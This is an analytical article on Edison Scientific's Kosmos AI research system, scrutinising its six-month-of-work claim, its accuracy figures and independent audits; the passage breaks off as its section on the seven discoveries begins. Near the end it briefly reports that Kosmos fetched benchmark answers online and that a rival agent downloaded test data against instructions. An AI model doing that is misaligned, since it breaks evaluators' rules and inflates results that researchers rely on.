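# Edison Scientific's 2025 claim that one Kosmos run equals six months of research

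## What did Edison Scientific claim, and what does Kosmos do?

Kosmos is an AI system that analyses scientific data and searches the research literature, working for hours without human direction. Edison Scientific, a San Francisco company, launched it on 5 November 2025. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) claimed in the launch post, *Kosmos*, that one run of the system does work that would take a scientist about six months, that 79.4% of its conclusions are accurate, and that it had already made seven discoveries. Sam Rodriques is Edison's chief executive, and Michaela Hinks supervised the project.

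The six-month claim is accurate as a report of opinion. Seven scientists who had worked with Edison estimated, on average, that one run equaled 6.14 months of research. The claim is much weaker as a measurement, because Edison did not time anyone doing the same work, and expert evaluators rejected about a fifth of the statements they checked in a sample of Kosmos reports. A fair reading is that one run can do analysis and reading that would take a person months, though that person might not have chosen to do all of it.

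### FutureHouse, Robin and the new company

Edison came out of FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory that Rodriques and Andrew White founded in 2023 with money mainly from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. FutureHouse aimed to build an "AI Scientist", a system that takes a broad research question and returns discoveries. In May 2025 it opened a platform where outside researchers could use its agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task using tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter.

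FutureHouse's earlier AI Scientist, Robin, proposed hypotheses, mostly about possible treatments, by alternating between searching the literature and analysing data. Rodriques and Hinks trace its main weakness to the finite context of language models. A model can take in only so much text at once, which limits how many steps a system that relies on it can take before its work becomes incoherent. Kosmos was an attempt to get past that limit.

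On the day Kosmos launched, FutureHouse spun out Edison as a commercial company and gave it the platform. Rodriques and White (2025), in *Announcing Edison Scientific*, explained that senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had asked about the agents, and that building a product and supporting customers was a poor use of philanthropic funds. Some staff moved to Edison, and Rodriques and White continued to run both organisations "for the time being", with controls against self-dealing. The six-month figure therefore first appeared on the day the new company began charging for Kosmos.

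### What happens in a run

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), the technical report that accompanied the launch, describes how the system works. For each run, a scientist writes a research objective and supplies a dataset, and Kosmos works from these for up to 12 hours. It does no laboratory work and collects no measurements of its own.

Kosmos works in cycles. In each cycle, it starts up to ten tasks in parallel and assigns each to a copy of one of two agents. The data analysis agent writes and runs code in a Jupyter notebook, a document that keeps code and its output together. The literature agent finds and reads papers. The record of one agent carrying out one task is called a trajectory.

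When the tasks finish, Kosmos adds summaries of the results to its world model, a structured store that all the agents share, and queries it to propose tasks for the next cycle. For example, in a run on ageing mouse neurons, an analysis task identified a gene, a literature task established what the gene does, and later analysis tasks checked whether related genes compensated for its decline. Edison regards the world model as the core innovation. No single agent has to hold the whole investigation in its context, and each agent can use summaries of what the others found.

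Once Kosmos judges the objective complete, it writes three or four reports. Every statement in them cites either a paper or a code notebook, so readers can trace the results of Kosmos's own analyses to the code that produced them.

An average run contains 166 data analysis trajectories and 36 literature trajectories. Together they execute 42,000 lines of code, 9.8 times as many as Robin, and read 1,500 papers. That is roughly 250 lines per analysis and 40 papers per literature task. Mitchener and colleagues write that a typical discovery narrative makes 25 claims and draws on eight or nine trajectories. If each of the three or four reports is one such narrative, a run's output rests directly on 24 to 36 of its roughly 200 trajectories. The others may have steered the search or led nowhere, but either way the amount of activity in a run is a poor guide to how much it finds.

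At launch a run cost $200, with some free use for academics. Rodriques and Hinks called this price heavily discounted and expected it to rise. They advised customers to think of Kosmos as being like a reagent kit for high-value questions, not a chatbot.

### How an estimate became a fact

Edison and FutureHouse have put the six-month result in several ways, and the differences matter. Besides the launch documents, FutureHouse repeats it on the "about us" page of its website and in an undated explainer, FutureHouse's *What is an AI Scientist?*

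| Where | Wording | Whose judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchener and colleagues, abstract | A 20-cycle run "performed the equivalent of 6 months of their own research time on average" | Collaborators "reported" it |
| Rodriques and Hinks, introduction | Kosmos "can do in one day what would take them 6 months" | Beta users "estimate" it |
| Rodriques and Hinks, later section | One run "can accomplish work equivalent to 6 months" for a doctoral or postdoctoral researcher | "our finding" |
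| FutureHouse, "about us" page | One day of the system "can accomplish what human scientists accomplish in 6 months" | Nobody named |
| FutureHouse, explainer | Kosmos "can compress 6 months of research into a single day" | Nobody named |

In the first version, which is modest, particular people estimated how long certain findings would have taken them, with their own projects in mind. The last two versions leave out who made the estimates and which findings they covered, and equate a day of Kosmos with half a year of science in general. This broadening began in the technical report, where Mitchener and colleagues write in the discussion section that Kosmos is, to their knowledge, the first AI Scientist that "can carry out months of work in a single run", without mentioning there who estimated the months.

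The FutureHouse explainer includes White's definition of an AI Scientist as a system that turns a general research direction into experimental results and a paper that could pass peer review. FutureHouse acknowledges that no system, including its own, has fully met this standard, yet it makes the six-month claim further down the same page.

Coverage of the launch brought the figure to a wider audience. Digital Watch's *AI Scientist Kosmos links every conclusion to code and citations* opened with praise from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who called Kosmos an exciting step toward automated discovery. The article attributed the figure to "early users estimating" the saving. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) left out that attribution when it wrote, in the caption to a promotional video that March, that Kosmos "compresses six months of work into a single day". NVIDIA had a commercial interest, since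 Kosmos runs on its hardware and the video was about Kosmos's use of it. Neither Altman's endorsement nor NVIDIA's caption added evidence for the figure.

### The limits Edison gave at launch

Edison was more careful about Kosmos than the headline suggests. Mitchener and colleagues list several technical limits. Kosmos could handle datasets only up to about 5 gigabytes and did poorly with raw data such as images or unprocessed sequencing files. It could not fetch public datasets by itself, either for reference or to check a result against independent data. Scientists could not redirect it between cycles.

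Rewording the objective or preparing the data differently could change the direction of a Kosmos run, as the team saw in preliminary runs for three of the seven discoveries. Even with identical inputs, separate runs might not reach the same findings.

Rodriques and Hinks warned that Kosmos "often goes down rabbit holes", pursuing results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant. Mitchener and colleagues added that it tends to invent unusual metrics that are often statistically sound but hard to interpret. In Edison's experience, Kosmos was more likely to pursue irrelevant results in longer runs, and Rodriques and Hinks expected that runs might start to lose value beyond some depth. Edison's staff often ran Kosmos several times on the same objective to sample the different paths it might take.

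These admissions matter for the six-month claim because it is about a single run. A laboratory that follows Edison's practice will pay for several runs, and an expert must then read the reports and work out which findings are both true and worth having. Mitchener and colleagues describe this job as time-intensive, and no automated method can yet do it reliably. Neither the $200 price nor the comparison of one day with six months includes that labour.

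### Kosmos after the launch

In December 2025, Rodriques and White announced that Edison had raised $70 million in a seed round led by Triatomic Capital, Spark Capital and a biotech investor they did not name (*We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science*, 2025). Rachel Metz of Bloomberg reported that the round valued Edison at $250 million. A run still cost 200 credits, and academics received 650 free credits a month, enough for three runs. Rodriques and White promised that Kosmos would soon find data automatically and that users would be able to steer it.

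The version that delivered on this, in May 2026, was close to a new product. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) calls the launch system "Legacy Kosmos" and describes it as "a beast of an agent" that took one prompt and then worked for days. When someone asked whether it was safe to take two Claritin tablets in a day, it returned a complex pharmacokinetic model that drew on patents and clinical trials. The new version keeps the world model but puts it inside a single persistent agent that writes code for whatever it needs, whereas the old system routed tasks to specialised agents. The new agent discusses the approach with the researcher, accepts corrections as it works and can hand work to subagents.

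Edison also began requiring researchers to apply for access to Kosmos, while keeping the legacy interface available "for a limited time" (Rodriques, 2026, *Building AI-Native Biopharma*). Academics got a one-time grant of 2,000 credits instead of the monthly allowance. All the launch figures, including the six-month claim, describe the older system.

*Nature* published a paper from the group in the same week, and White and colleagues present it as the first paper on the principles underlying Kosmos. The paper was about Robin, according to Particle.news' *DeepMind and Edison Publish AI ‘Scientist’ Systems as Edison Seals Incyte Deal*, so *Nature*'s reviewers did not assess the six-month estimate.

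Edison's customers are now largely drug developers. The American drug company Incyte agreed in May 2026 to use Kosmos in its research, starting with choosing and validating drug targets. In June, Edison formed a partnership with Population Health Partners, an incubator behind the obesity-drug company Metsera. Edison Scientific's *Creating novel biotechs focused on population scale diseases* describes a plan to use Kosmos throughout the incubator's process for creating companies. Pfizer followed on 29 October with an agreement covering its research and development pipeline, according to *Edison Scientific*, a news summary on the jobs site Simplify.

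Edison seems to have stopped leading with the six-month figure. The figure does not appear in White and colleagues' account of the rebuilt system, in the announcement of the Incyte deal, or on Edison's home page, which in November 2026 promoted Kosmos as a way to shorten drug development and raise its chance of success. The closest claim on the home page is a testimonial from Tonio Buonassisi, a professor of mechanical engineering and a co-author of the technical report. He credits Kosmos with about 292 analysis trajectories in 24 hours and with insights his team had missed "despite weeks of analysis". In its biography *Samuel Rodriques*, the Milken Institute, a policy institute, highlights output rather than time, citing more than 10,000 "novel scientific findings" since launch.

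Edison did not retract or correct the estimate in any of these places, and FutureHouse, which Rodriques also heads, has kept it on its website. Edison still treats measurement as unfinished work. White, Skarlinski and Hinks (2026) put learning how "to measure and assess AI scientists" first among their research aims in *Announcing Edison Advances* that July.

The agreements with drug companies are good evidence of demand, but they do not test the six-month figure, which was about a system those companies are not deploying. Incyte and Edison Scientific said they would measure how their collaboration affects the quality of decisions and the long-term productivity of Incyte's pipeline. Neither measure would show how many months of a scientist's work one run replaces.

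## How was the six-month figure obtained, and what does it measure?

The six-month figure comes from a survey of seven scientists. Edison supported it with two other estimates of about four months each, one based on the number of tasks in a run and the other on how long people had taken to reach three of the same findings. The three estimates measure different things, so their rough agreement is weaker support for the figure than it seems.

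### The survey

The seven scientists were beta users from academic groups that collaborated with Edison. According to Rodriques and Hinks, each scientist supplied a research objective, Edison's staff ran Kosmos on it, and the scientist then estimated how long it would have taken to reach the same conclusion. For 20-cycle runs, the estimates averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49.

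The average is imprecise because it comes from only seven answers. Its standard error is 2.49 divided by the square root of 7, or 0.94 months, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.8 to 8.4 months. The seven respondents were already working with Edison, but the calculation treats them as a random sample of possible users, so the interval does not account for any optimism they shared. Mitchener and colleagues credit ten of their co-authors, including Hinks, with scientific evaluation of Kosmos's output, but do not say which of them answered the survey or whether each respondent rated the only run on an objective or one of several.

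Mitchener and colleagues print the questionnaire in their supplement. Edison first asked the scientists to recall a similar claim from their own past work and how long it took once they had the data. The scientists then read the Kosmos report and listed the findings they considered valuable. For the six-month figure, Edison asked how long their lab would typically take, without AI tools, to generate findings like those in the report if it received the data on 1 January. The answer was to be in "elapsed calendar time", including reading, coming up with ideas and doing the analyses. Edison asked separately how many full-time employees would be working on the project during that period.

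Calendar time and labour can differ greatly. A project that lasts 6.14 months takes about three months of labour if a postdoc spends half their time on it, but more than ten if 1.7 full-time staff work on it, to use one of the questionnaire's example answers. Edison collected the staffing data needed to convert calendar time into labour, but Mitchener and colleagues do not report those answers or say whether the 6.14 months takes them into account. Rodriques and Hinks describe the result as six months of work by "a PhD or postdoctoral scientist", which is a claim about labour. If 6.14 is the average answer to the calendar question, it does not support that description, and the true labour figure could be lower or higher.

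The wording also leaves unclear whether the scientists were estimating the time for everything in a report or only for the findings they had just listed as valuable. We also don't know whether the lab would have thought such findings worth the time, because the scientists were asked only how long the work would take.

### Counting the tasks

For its second estimate, Edison added up the time a scientist would need to do the work in a run, assuming 15 minutes to read a paper and 2 hours to complete a data analysis. In an average run, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers, equivalent to 375 hours, and performs 166 analyses, equivalent to 332 hours. The total is 707 hours, or 4.1 expert-months at 174 hours a month. Mitchener and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.85 months across six runs, although their figure caption refers to seven.

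The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Assumption | Hours | Expert-months |
|---|---|---|
| Edison's inputs | 707 | 4.1 |
| 3 minutes per paper | 407 | 2.3 |
| 30 minutes per paper | 1,082 | 6.2 |
| 1 hour per analysis | 541 | 3.1 |
| 150 papers and 25 analyses, at Edison's rates | 87.5 | 0.5 |

Fifteen minutes is quick for reading a whole paper closely but slow for ruling out an irrelevant one, and most of 1,500 papers will be irrelevant to any one finding. The 2-hour figure has a weaker basis. Rodriques and Hinks say it is in line with estimates by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that current agents complete about half the time. Those estimates don't show how long a person would need for a typical analysis in a Kosmos run.

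The last row of the table matters most because a scientist who knows the field will not read 1,500 papers or try 166 analyses to answer one question. Someone who could answer it with a tenth of the reading and 25 analyses would need about two weeks. This assumption is not extreme, since Kosmos's reports directly cite only about 24 to 36 of a run's roughly 200 trajectories, and that share of 707 hours is 84 to 126 hours. That range probably underestimates the human effort, because people also follow leads that come to nothing, and some of the uncited trajectories will have ruled out explanations that a careful scientist would also want to rule out.

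The tally estimates time from how much Kosmos reads and how many analyses it runs. A run that found nothing would therefore score the same 4.1 months as an equally active run that found something important. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations also do not capture whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to yield new or interesting insights.

### Findings that people had already made

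Three of the seven discoveries reproduced results that human scientists had reached independently. Rodriques and Hinks say that the original work behind each took about four months, and that Kosmos recovered the core findings in a single run. They consider this estimate "much more objective" than the survey, and it improves on the other two estimates in that people actually did the work.

They also point out the main problem with the four-month figure: nobody knows what fraction of their time the scientists spent on those findings. The questionnaire's opening questions asked for this kind of duration, in calendar time, so the figure may well have come from the same survey. If it did, it is not a fully separate check.

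There are other reasons for caution. The comparison covers three runs that succeeded, so it cannot show how often a run recovers four months of work. Kosmos also started from questions that people had already narrowed. In the research objective for the run on brain cooling in mice, for example, Kosmos was told that the treatment protected the brain only when the animals' temperature fell, and was asked which metabolic changes might explain this. One of the three findings was also in a preprint that appeared before the training cutoff of the language models in Kosmos, as Rodriques and Hinks acknowledge elsewhere in the launch post, so the models may have already seen the answer and not needed to work it out.

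### Do longer runs do proportionally more?

Edison also asked the academic groups to evaluate Kosmos's output after 5 and 10 cycles. Rodriques and Hinks say these evaluations were blinded, which is a strength, and that perceived work "scales linearly" with the depth of a run. They call the result one of the first scaling laws for scientific research.

The estimated time rises linearly with the number of cycles, but not proportionally. Mitchener and colleagues report that it roughly doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, while the number of cycles quadrupled. If 20 cycles are worth 6.14 months, then 5 cycles are worth about 3.1 months. The first five cycles would average about 0.6 months each and the next fifteen about 0.2 months each.

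A straight line can fit these points, but it would value a run with no cycles at about two months, so the relationship cannot be linear down to zero cycles. A square-root curve, which has diminishing returns, fits the two endpoints equally well. At 10 cycles, the line predicts 4.1 months and the curve 4.3. The estimates are too few and vary too much, by months, to show which is right. The scientists also reported more valuable findings in longer runs, so the extra cycles added something. But the evidence is too limited to establish a general rule, and it does not support assuming that a 40-cycle run would do a year's work.

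Edison does not assume this either, since it warns that very long runs might lose value. The work on Alzheimer's disease, one of the seven discoveries, may show such a decline. The team ran Kosmos for 35 iterations and generated reports after the 8th and the 35th. They found the earlier report more cohesive, wrote new titles and summaries based on it, and had Kosmos produce a final report from those summaries and the trajectories of the whole run.

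### Work outside the comparison

The survey counts time from when the data arrive, which in much of biology is late in the project. In the brain-cooling study, researchers injected mice with a virus and waited at least three weeks to check that it had taken effect before they could run the experiment and collect tissue. The study of ageing neurons used mice up to 28 months old. Kosmos does not shorten this work or carry out experiments to test its proposals. At launch, Edison was still testing the ageing result and others in the laboratory.

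People also prepared the data. For the run on type 2 diabetes, researchers predicted which genetic variants disrupt the binding sites of gene-regulating proteins, combined the predictions with several other genetic datasets, and gave Kosmos a table of 68,000 variant–protein pairs and a dictionary explaining each column. Collaborators found that Kosmos worked best with clearly labelled, well-formatted and normalised data. A lab that imagines receiving data on 1 January may include some of this preparation in its estimate, which would then count work done by people as work done by Kosmos.

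Repeat runs are also missing. The instructions for the solar-cell run warned that Kosmos had "previously miscalculated" a measure of device performance, so at least one earlier attempt had shaped them.

### Can people estimate how much time AI saves them?

Edison's Rodriques and Hinks write that they were "very skeptical" of the survey result at first and that human estimates of time saved are "intrinsically suspect". They came to believe the figure because the task count and the reproduced findings also suggested months of work.

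An experiment supports their suspicion of self-estimates. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source software developers list 246 tasks from their own projects, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to speed them up.

That result is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back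 some tasks to avoid having to do them without it. But METR still thinks developers' own reports of very high speedups may be quite unreliable.

The trials show that skilled people can misjudge even the direction of AI's effect on work they know well. They provide little direct evidence about Kosmos, since they involved programmers working alongside an assistant on tasks of an hour or two. Edison's seven scientists had the harder job of imagining a months-long project they had not done. Their errors did not necessarily favour Kosmos, as people often underestimate how long their own projects will take.

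In METR's follow-up, some developers also said that they took on different tasks when they had AI agents, favouring those the agents did well. The time saved on such tasks can overstate the value gained, because the developers might not have done them otherwise. Likewise, the time saved on 166 analyses can overstate the value of a Kosmos run to a scientist who would have run only 25. A laboratory that buys a run should therefore not expect it to free six months of staff time.

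### METR's task lengths

Rodriques and Hinks argued that if the six-month estimate is right, METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete are "likely overly simplistic". They cited PaperQA2, a FutureHouse literature agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write accurate, well-cited encyclopedia articles. Writing one would take a person far longer than the 4 to 15 minutes that METR's work implied for GPT-4o. They also cited GPT-5, which could produce proofs that seemed likely to take a person more than the roughly 4 hours they gave as METR's estimate for that model.

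METR's measure is called the time horizon. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, well below the 4 hours in Edison's post.

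Edison is right that the length of task an agent can manage depends on the kind of task, and METR also expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. But the six-month figure does not show that METR's numbers are too low, because METR does not add up small tasks. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task, because many people could split the work between them. Much of a Kosmos run could be split in the same way, with different people doing the reading and most of the analyses within a cycle at the same time. The cycles do build on each other, so a run is more than a set of 200 unrelated tasks, and the longest chain of dependent steps is about 20 cycles. That is substantial work, but it is not comparable to a single problem that would occupy one person for six months.

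Time horizons have risen a lot since Kosmos's launch. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 hours for its predecessor less than three months earlier. The interval around the new estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. By May 2026 METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

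Reanalyses of the data support this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes, so an hour of human time is not a constant unit of difficulty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that treating the human times differently hardly changed the rate of growth, but that a plausible systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

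Month-long tasks are even harder to interpret. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) pointed out that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human work that takes months requires collaboration. Edison's estimate was therefore in a range where even METR, which times people for this purpose, does not trust its own numbers.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered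 none of the results useful. Deciding which analyses of a dataset are worth running also takes judgment, so rapid gains on coding tasks do not by themselves show that AI systems have become as good at choosing research directions.

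## How accurate are the statements in Kosmos reports?

In Edison's own test, expert scientists found support for about four in five statements from Kosmos reports, but for only 11 of the 19 statements that interpreted results. Outside researchers have since run a few tests with mixed results, but none was large enough to confirm or replace Edison's rates.

### Edison's test

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports they considered representative and classified each as data analysis, literature review or interpretation. Expert scientists then marked each as supported or refuted. Mitchener and colleagues give the results only as percentages, but only one set of counts totaling 102 fits them all.

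| Type of statement | Supported (inferred) | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The intervals were calculated from the inferred counts using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. They are probably too narrow because they treat the statements as independent, but all 102 came from three reports, and one mishandled table can cause several errors in the same report. Even so, the low score for interpretation is unlikely to be due to chance. If interpretations were as accurate as the other statements, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time.

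Mitchener and colleagues do not explain what made the three reports representative. At least one was based on the brain-cooling data behind one of the seven showcased discoveries. Edison told the evaluators that the statements were a random sample from each report, so any favourable selection would have been in the choice of reports.

In the launch post, Rodriques and Hinks wrote that 79.4% of Kosmos's "conclusions" are accurate. Of the 102 statements tested, more than half gave the result of an analysis, such as a correlation between two molecules, and over a quarter described existing literature, so most were not conclusions in the ordinary sense. The interpretations were the closest to conclusions, and they were the least accurate. Mitchener and colleagues think this is because Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and they report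 that evaluators found its claims excessively strong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, describes the test more carefully than the launch post does, giving separate rates for data analysis and interpretation and attributing them to "selected Kosmos reports".

### What counted as accurate

The evaluators did not see Kosmos's code or the papers it cited, and Edison told them not to follow the links in the reports. For a data analysis statement, they received the dataset and wrote their own analysis in Python. They marked the statement as supported if they could reproduce its central idea, even if their numbers differed somewhat. This is a good test because an analysis written from scratch will not be affected by a bug in Kosmos's code.

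One such statement was that the correlation between betaine and carnosine, two small molecules in the brains of the cooled mice, fell from 0.910 to 0.744 and lost statistical significance when Kosmos controlled for a third molecule. The evaluator reproduced this exactly. Another was that, in mice kept warm, carnosine had a very strong negative correlation with the proportion of certain polyunsaturated fats. The evaluator found a weak, non-significant relationship, and thought Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice.

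To check literature statements, the evaluators searched for evidence themselves. They were supposed to mark a statement as refuted if any part was obviously wrong, but could mark it as supported if some parts were confirmed and others were ambiguous. For example, one evaluator agreed that carnosine binds metal ions but refuted a statement that described it as having specialised roles at the cell membrane.

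To judge an interpretation, evaluators got a summary of the relevant results, assumed it was correct, and decided whether the statement was a reasonable inference from it. An interpretation could therefore pass even if the result it interpreted was false. If a conclusion depends on one data analysis and one interpretation, and errors in the two are unrelated, the chance that both hold is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 49.5%.

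However, an interpretation marked as refuted may still be true. For example, polyunsaturated fats made up a slightly larger share of a class of membrane fats in cooled mice than in warm ones (0.310 against 0.300), and Kosmos inferred that the brain was remodelling its membranes to cope with the cold. The evaluator objected that the control mice fell between the two groups and that the change might be too small to matter, but said more detailed data could support part of the claim. The 57.9% is therefore best read as the share of interpretations that the evidence justified.

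Evaluators could also answer "unsure". Edison reviewed those answers, and if a statement was malformed or lacked information, Edison clarified it or supplied the missing information and asked for a definite verdict. Mitchener and colleagues do not report how many statements needed this help. Customers reading a new report do not get it, so the published accuracy rate may be higher than the rate for reports as Kosmos writes them. Edison also did not run the same test on reports written by people, so it is unclear whether Kosmos was less accurate than a human analyst, or by how much.

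### Were the evaluators independent?

In their abstract, Mitchener and colleagues attribute the 79.4% accuracy figure to "independent scientists". They credit ten co-authors, nine of them from outside Edison, with evaluating Kosmos's output. That credit could refer to the 102 statements, the six-month survey or both, so it is unclear who checked the statements. Benjamin Chang and Jon Laurent of Edison coordinated the evaluation.

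Four of the nine outside co-authors also supplied datasets for the showcased discoveries, and one of the four, Dániel Barabási, lists FutureHouse among his affiliations. Any co-author has some interest in a good result. Edison's procedure limited how much this interest could affect the data analysis marks, because evaluators worked without Kosmos's code and had to submit their own notebook. The interpretation marks depended more on judgment, but the evaluators were hardly lenient with them.

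### What the error rate means for a user

A typical discovery narrative makes 25 claims, so at the average error rate about five will be wrong. The three or four narratives from a run would contain 15 to 21 errors. Some will be incidental, but others, like the mixed-up mice, could undermine a whole finding, and the user does not know in advance which errors are serious.

Readers can use the links to sources to check a report's statements, but not quickly. Edison's figure is 2 hours per analysis. If literature tasks are counted at the same rate, redoing the 24 to 36 trajectories behind a run's narratives would take 48 to 72 hours, or more than a week of full-time work. That is far less than six months, but more than half of the 87.5 hours in which, on the assumptions discussed earlier, a scientist who knew the field might have answered the question directly. A laboratory could save time by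 checking only the statements that an interesting finding depends on, or by reading the code instead of rewriting it.

However, reading the records does not reliably catch errors. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), Queen, Ciucă and colleagues took 50 claims from a Kosmos run on variable stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. They gave AI auditors Kosmos's notebooks and logs and asked them to find the altered claims. One alteration lowered the reported rate at which Kosmos's model confused two rare classes of star from 43% to 34%. Only five of nine auditors noticed, because the true figure was in a notebook's output, not in the main results table.

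Auditors did better with the records of DiscoveryAgent, a competing system that Queen and colleagues had designed to be easy to audit, but Kosmos's records also helped. When the auditors had only the altered claims, they scored 0.135 on Kosmos's claims, on a scale where 1 means finding every altered claim without flagging a sound one. They scored higher when they also had Kosmos's records.

Queen and colleagues also tested human reviewers, using a paper based on a DiscoveryAgent run. Four reviewers who had an hour with the paper and its code found one planted error between them, while four who could also question an AI auditor found an average of 3.5 each. The groups were tiny and the paper did not come from Kosmos, but the result suggests that access to the code is not enough for people to find errors in a quick check.

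Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate analysis is not necessarily worth doing. They value Kosmos for its ability to find true and interesting phenomena by exploring widely, and do not promise that it is always correct.

### An outside audit in radiation biology

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) is an audit of Kosmos published in the month Kosmos launched. Humza Nusrat works at Henry Ford Health in Detroit and Omar Nusrat at Toronto Metropolitan University, and neither lists a tie to Edison. They took three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated from public gene-expression datasets and tested whether the genes it had chosen predicted the outcome better than random genes. The comparison is useful because many arbitrary sets of genes can appear to predict how a cancer will progress, for instance by tracking how fast cells divide.

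Kosmos's hypothesis about DNA repair failed. The hypothesis was that cells with higher baseline activity in five DNA-damage genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps cells react to damage. The Nusrats measured that response as the average change in nine p53 target genes six hours after irradiation. Across four cell lines, the correlation was weak and in the wrong direction (Spearman's ρ = −0.40). Of 10,000 random five-gene sets, 75.6% had a correlation at least as strong in either direction.

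Nusrat and Nusrat call this hypothesis refuted, but "unsupported" would be more accurate. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance one time in 12. No result from these data could have established the hypothesis. This still counts against Kosmos, which had presented the link as an interesting discovery, according to the Nusrats.

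Nusrat and Nusrat tested Kosmos's two-part hypothesis about breast cancer in 16 cell lines. Kosmos had proposed that the baseline activity of the gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses one group of genes, and that the activity of another gene, CDO1, predicts how strongly radiation activates a different group. OGT had a correlation of only 0.23 with its group, and 34.1% of 10,000 random genes did at least as well (p = 0.341). CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched (p = 0.0039). Nusrat and Nusrat consider CDO1 a well-supported discovery and suggest investigating how it affects the response to radiation.

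The evidence for CDO1 is weaker than that p-value suggests. Kosmos proposed the gene after analysing the same 16 cell lines, so the test cannot distinguish a real effect from a chance correlation. If the dataset covered 20,000 genes, for example, about 80 would correlate as strongly as CDO1 by chance, and a system searching for strong correlations would be expected to find one. Confirming the link would require testing it in new cell lines.

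The remaining hypothesis was that the average activity of 12 genes predicts when prostate cancer will return after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. In 248 patients, this score had a concordance index of 0.613, which means that in about 61% of comparable pairs of patients, the one with the higher score relapsed sooner. Guessing would give 50%. Only 1.66% of 5,000 random 12-gene scores did as well. But the hazard ratio, which measures how much the risk of relapse rises with the score, was 2.46, and 37.4% of the random scores had an effect at least as large. The Nusrats therefore classed the result as uncertain.

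That verdict may be slightly harsh. A hazard ratio depends on the scale of the score, and Nusrat and Nusrat do not say they put the random scores on a common scale. The concordance index needs no such adjustment. On the other hand, Kosmos had used these patients' data, so the score might do worse in new patients.

The Nusrats counted one result as supported, one as false and one as uncertain, although OGT also failed. Three hypotheses from one field cannot establish an error rate, and the Nusrats acknowledge that they reused Kosmos's own datasets and that their random sets do not account for how genes work together in pathways. Their tally is also not comparable with the 79.4%, which came mostly from simpler statements. It is more comparable with Edison's 57.9% for interpretation, and is compatible with that figure.

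### Tests in 2026

Queen and colleagues also compared Kosmos with other systems on tasks that have known answers. One task was to build a model that sorts variable stars into seven classes by their changing brightness, using about 40,000 expert-labelled examples. Kosmos's model reached 85.12% balanced accuracy, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. DiscoveryAgent scored 86.23%, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.194). Kosmos beat a model built on features experts designed by hand (83.56%) and a general coding agent that kept working toward a fixed goal (84.05%).

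This is good independent evidence that Kosmos can analyse data competently, and it comes from a rival system's developers. But the task had a clear goal and a score to improve, so it did not test the kind of interpretation that went wrong in Edison's evaluation. The coding agent's result also suggests that much of this performance did not require a specialised AI Scientist.

Queen and colleagues excluded Kosmos from another task, predicting how mutations affect proteins, because its run had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet. Kosmos could not fetch public datasets at launch, so they may have tested a later version. DiscoveryAgent had also downloaded test data in an earlier round, despite instructions not to, and the team restored an earlier checkpoint and continued with tighter controls.

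Edison's marking rules would not necessarily catch leaks like this. If a model had access to the answers, an evaluator who repeats the analysis with the same files can reproduce its high score and mark the statement as supported, even though the model may do badly on new data.

Edison has not published a comparable accuracy rate for the rebuilt Kosmos. White and colleagues write that groups from Stanford, MIT, UCSF and elsewhere worked with Edison to validate that Kosmos can propose and test hypotheses "at the level of experts", but they do not say how many hypotheses there were or how many were wrong.

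## Were the seven discoveries correct, and were they new?

Most of the calculations behind the seven discoveries held up when people or software repeated them, but the biological explanations are largely untested. This fits Edison's accuracy test, in which interpretations were the least accurate.

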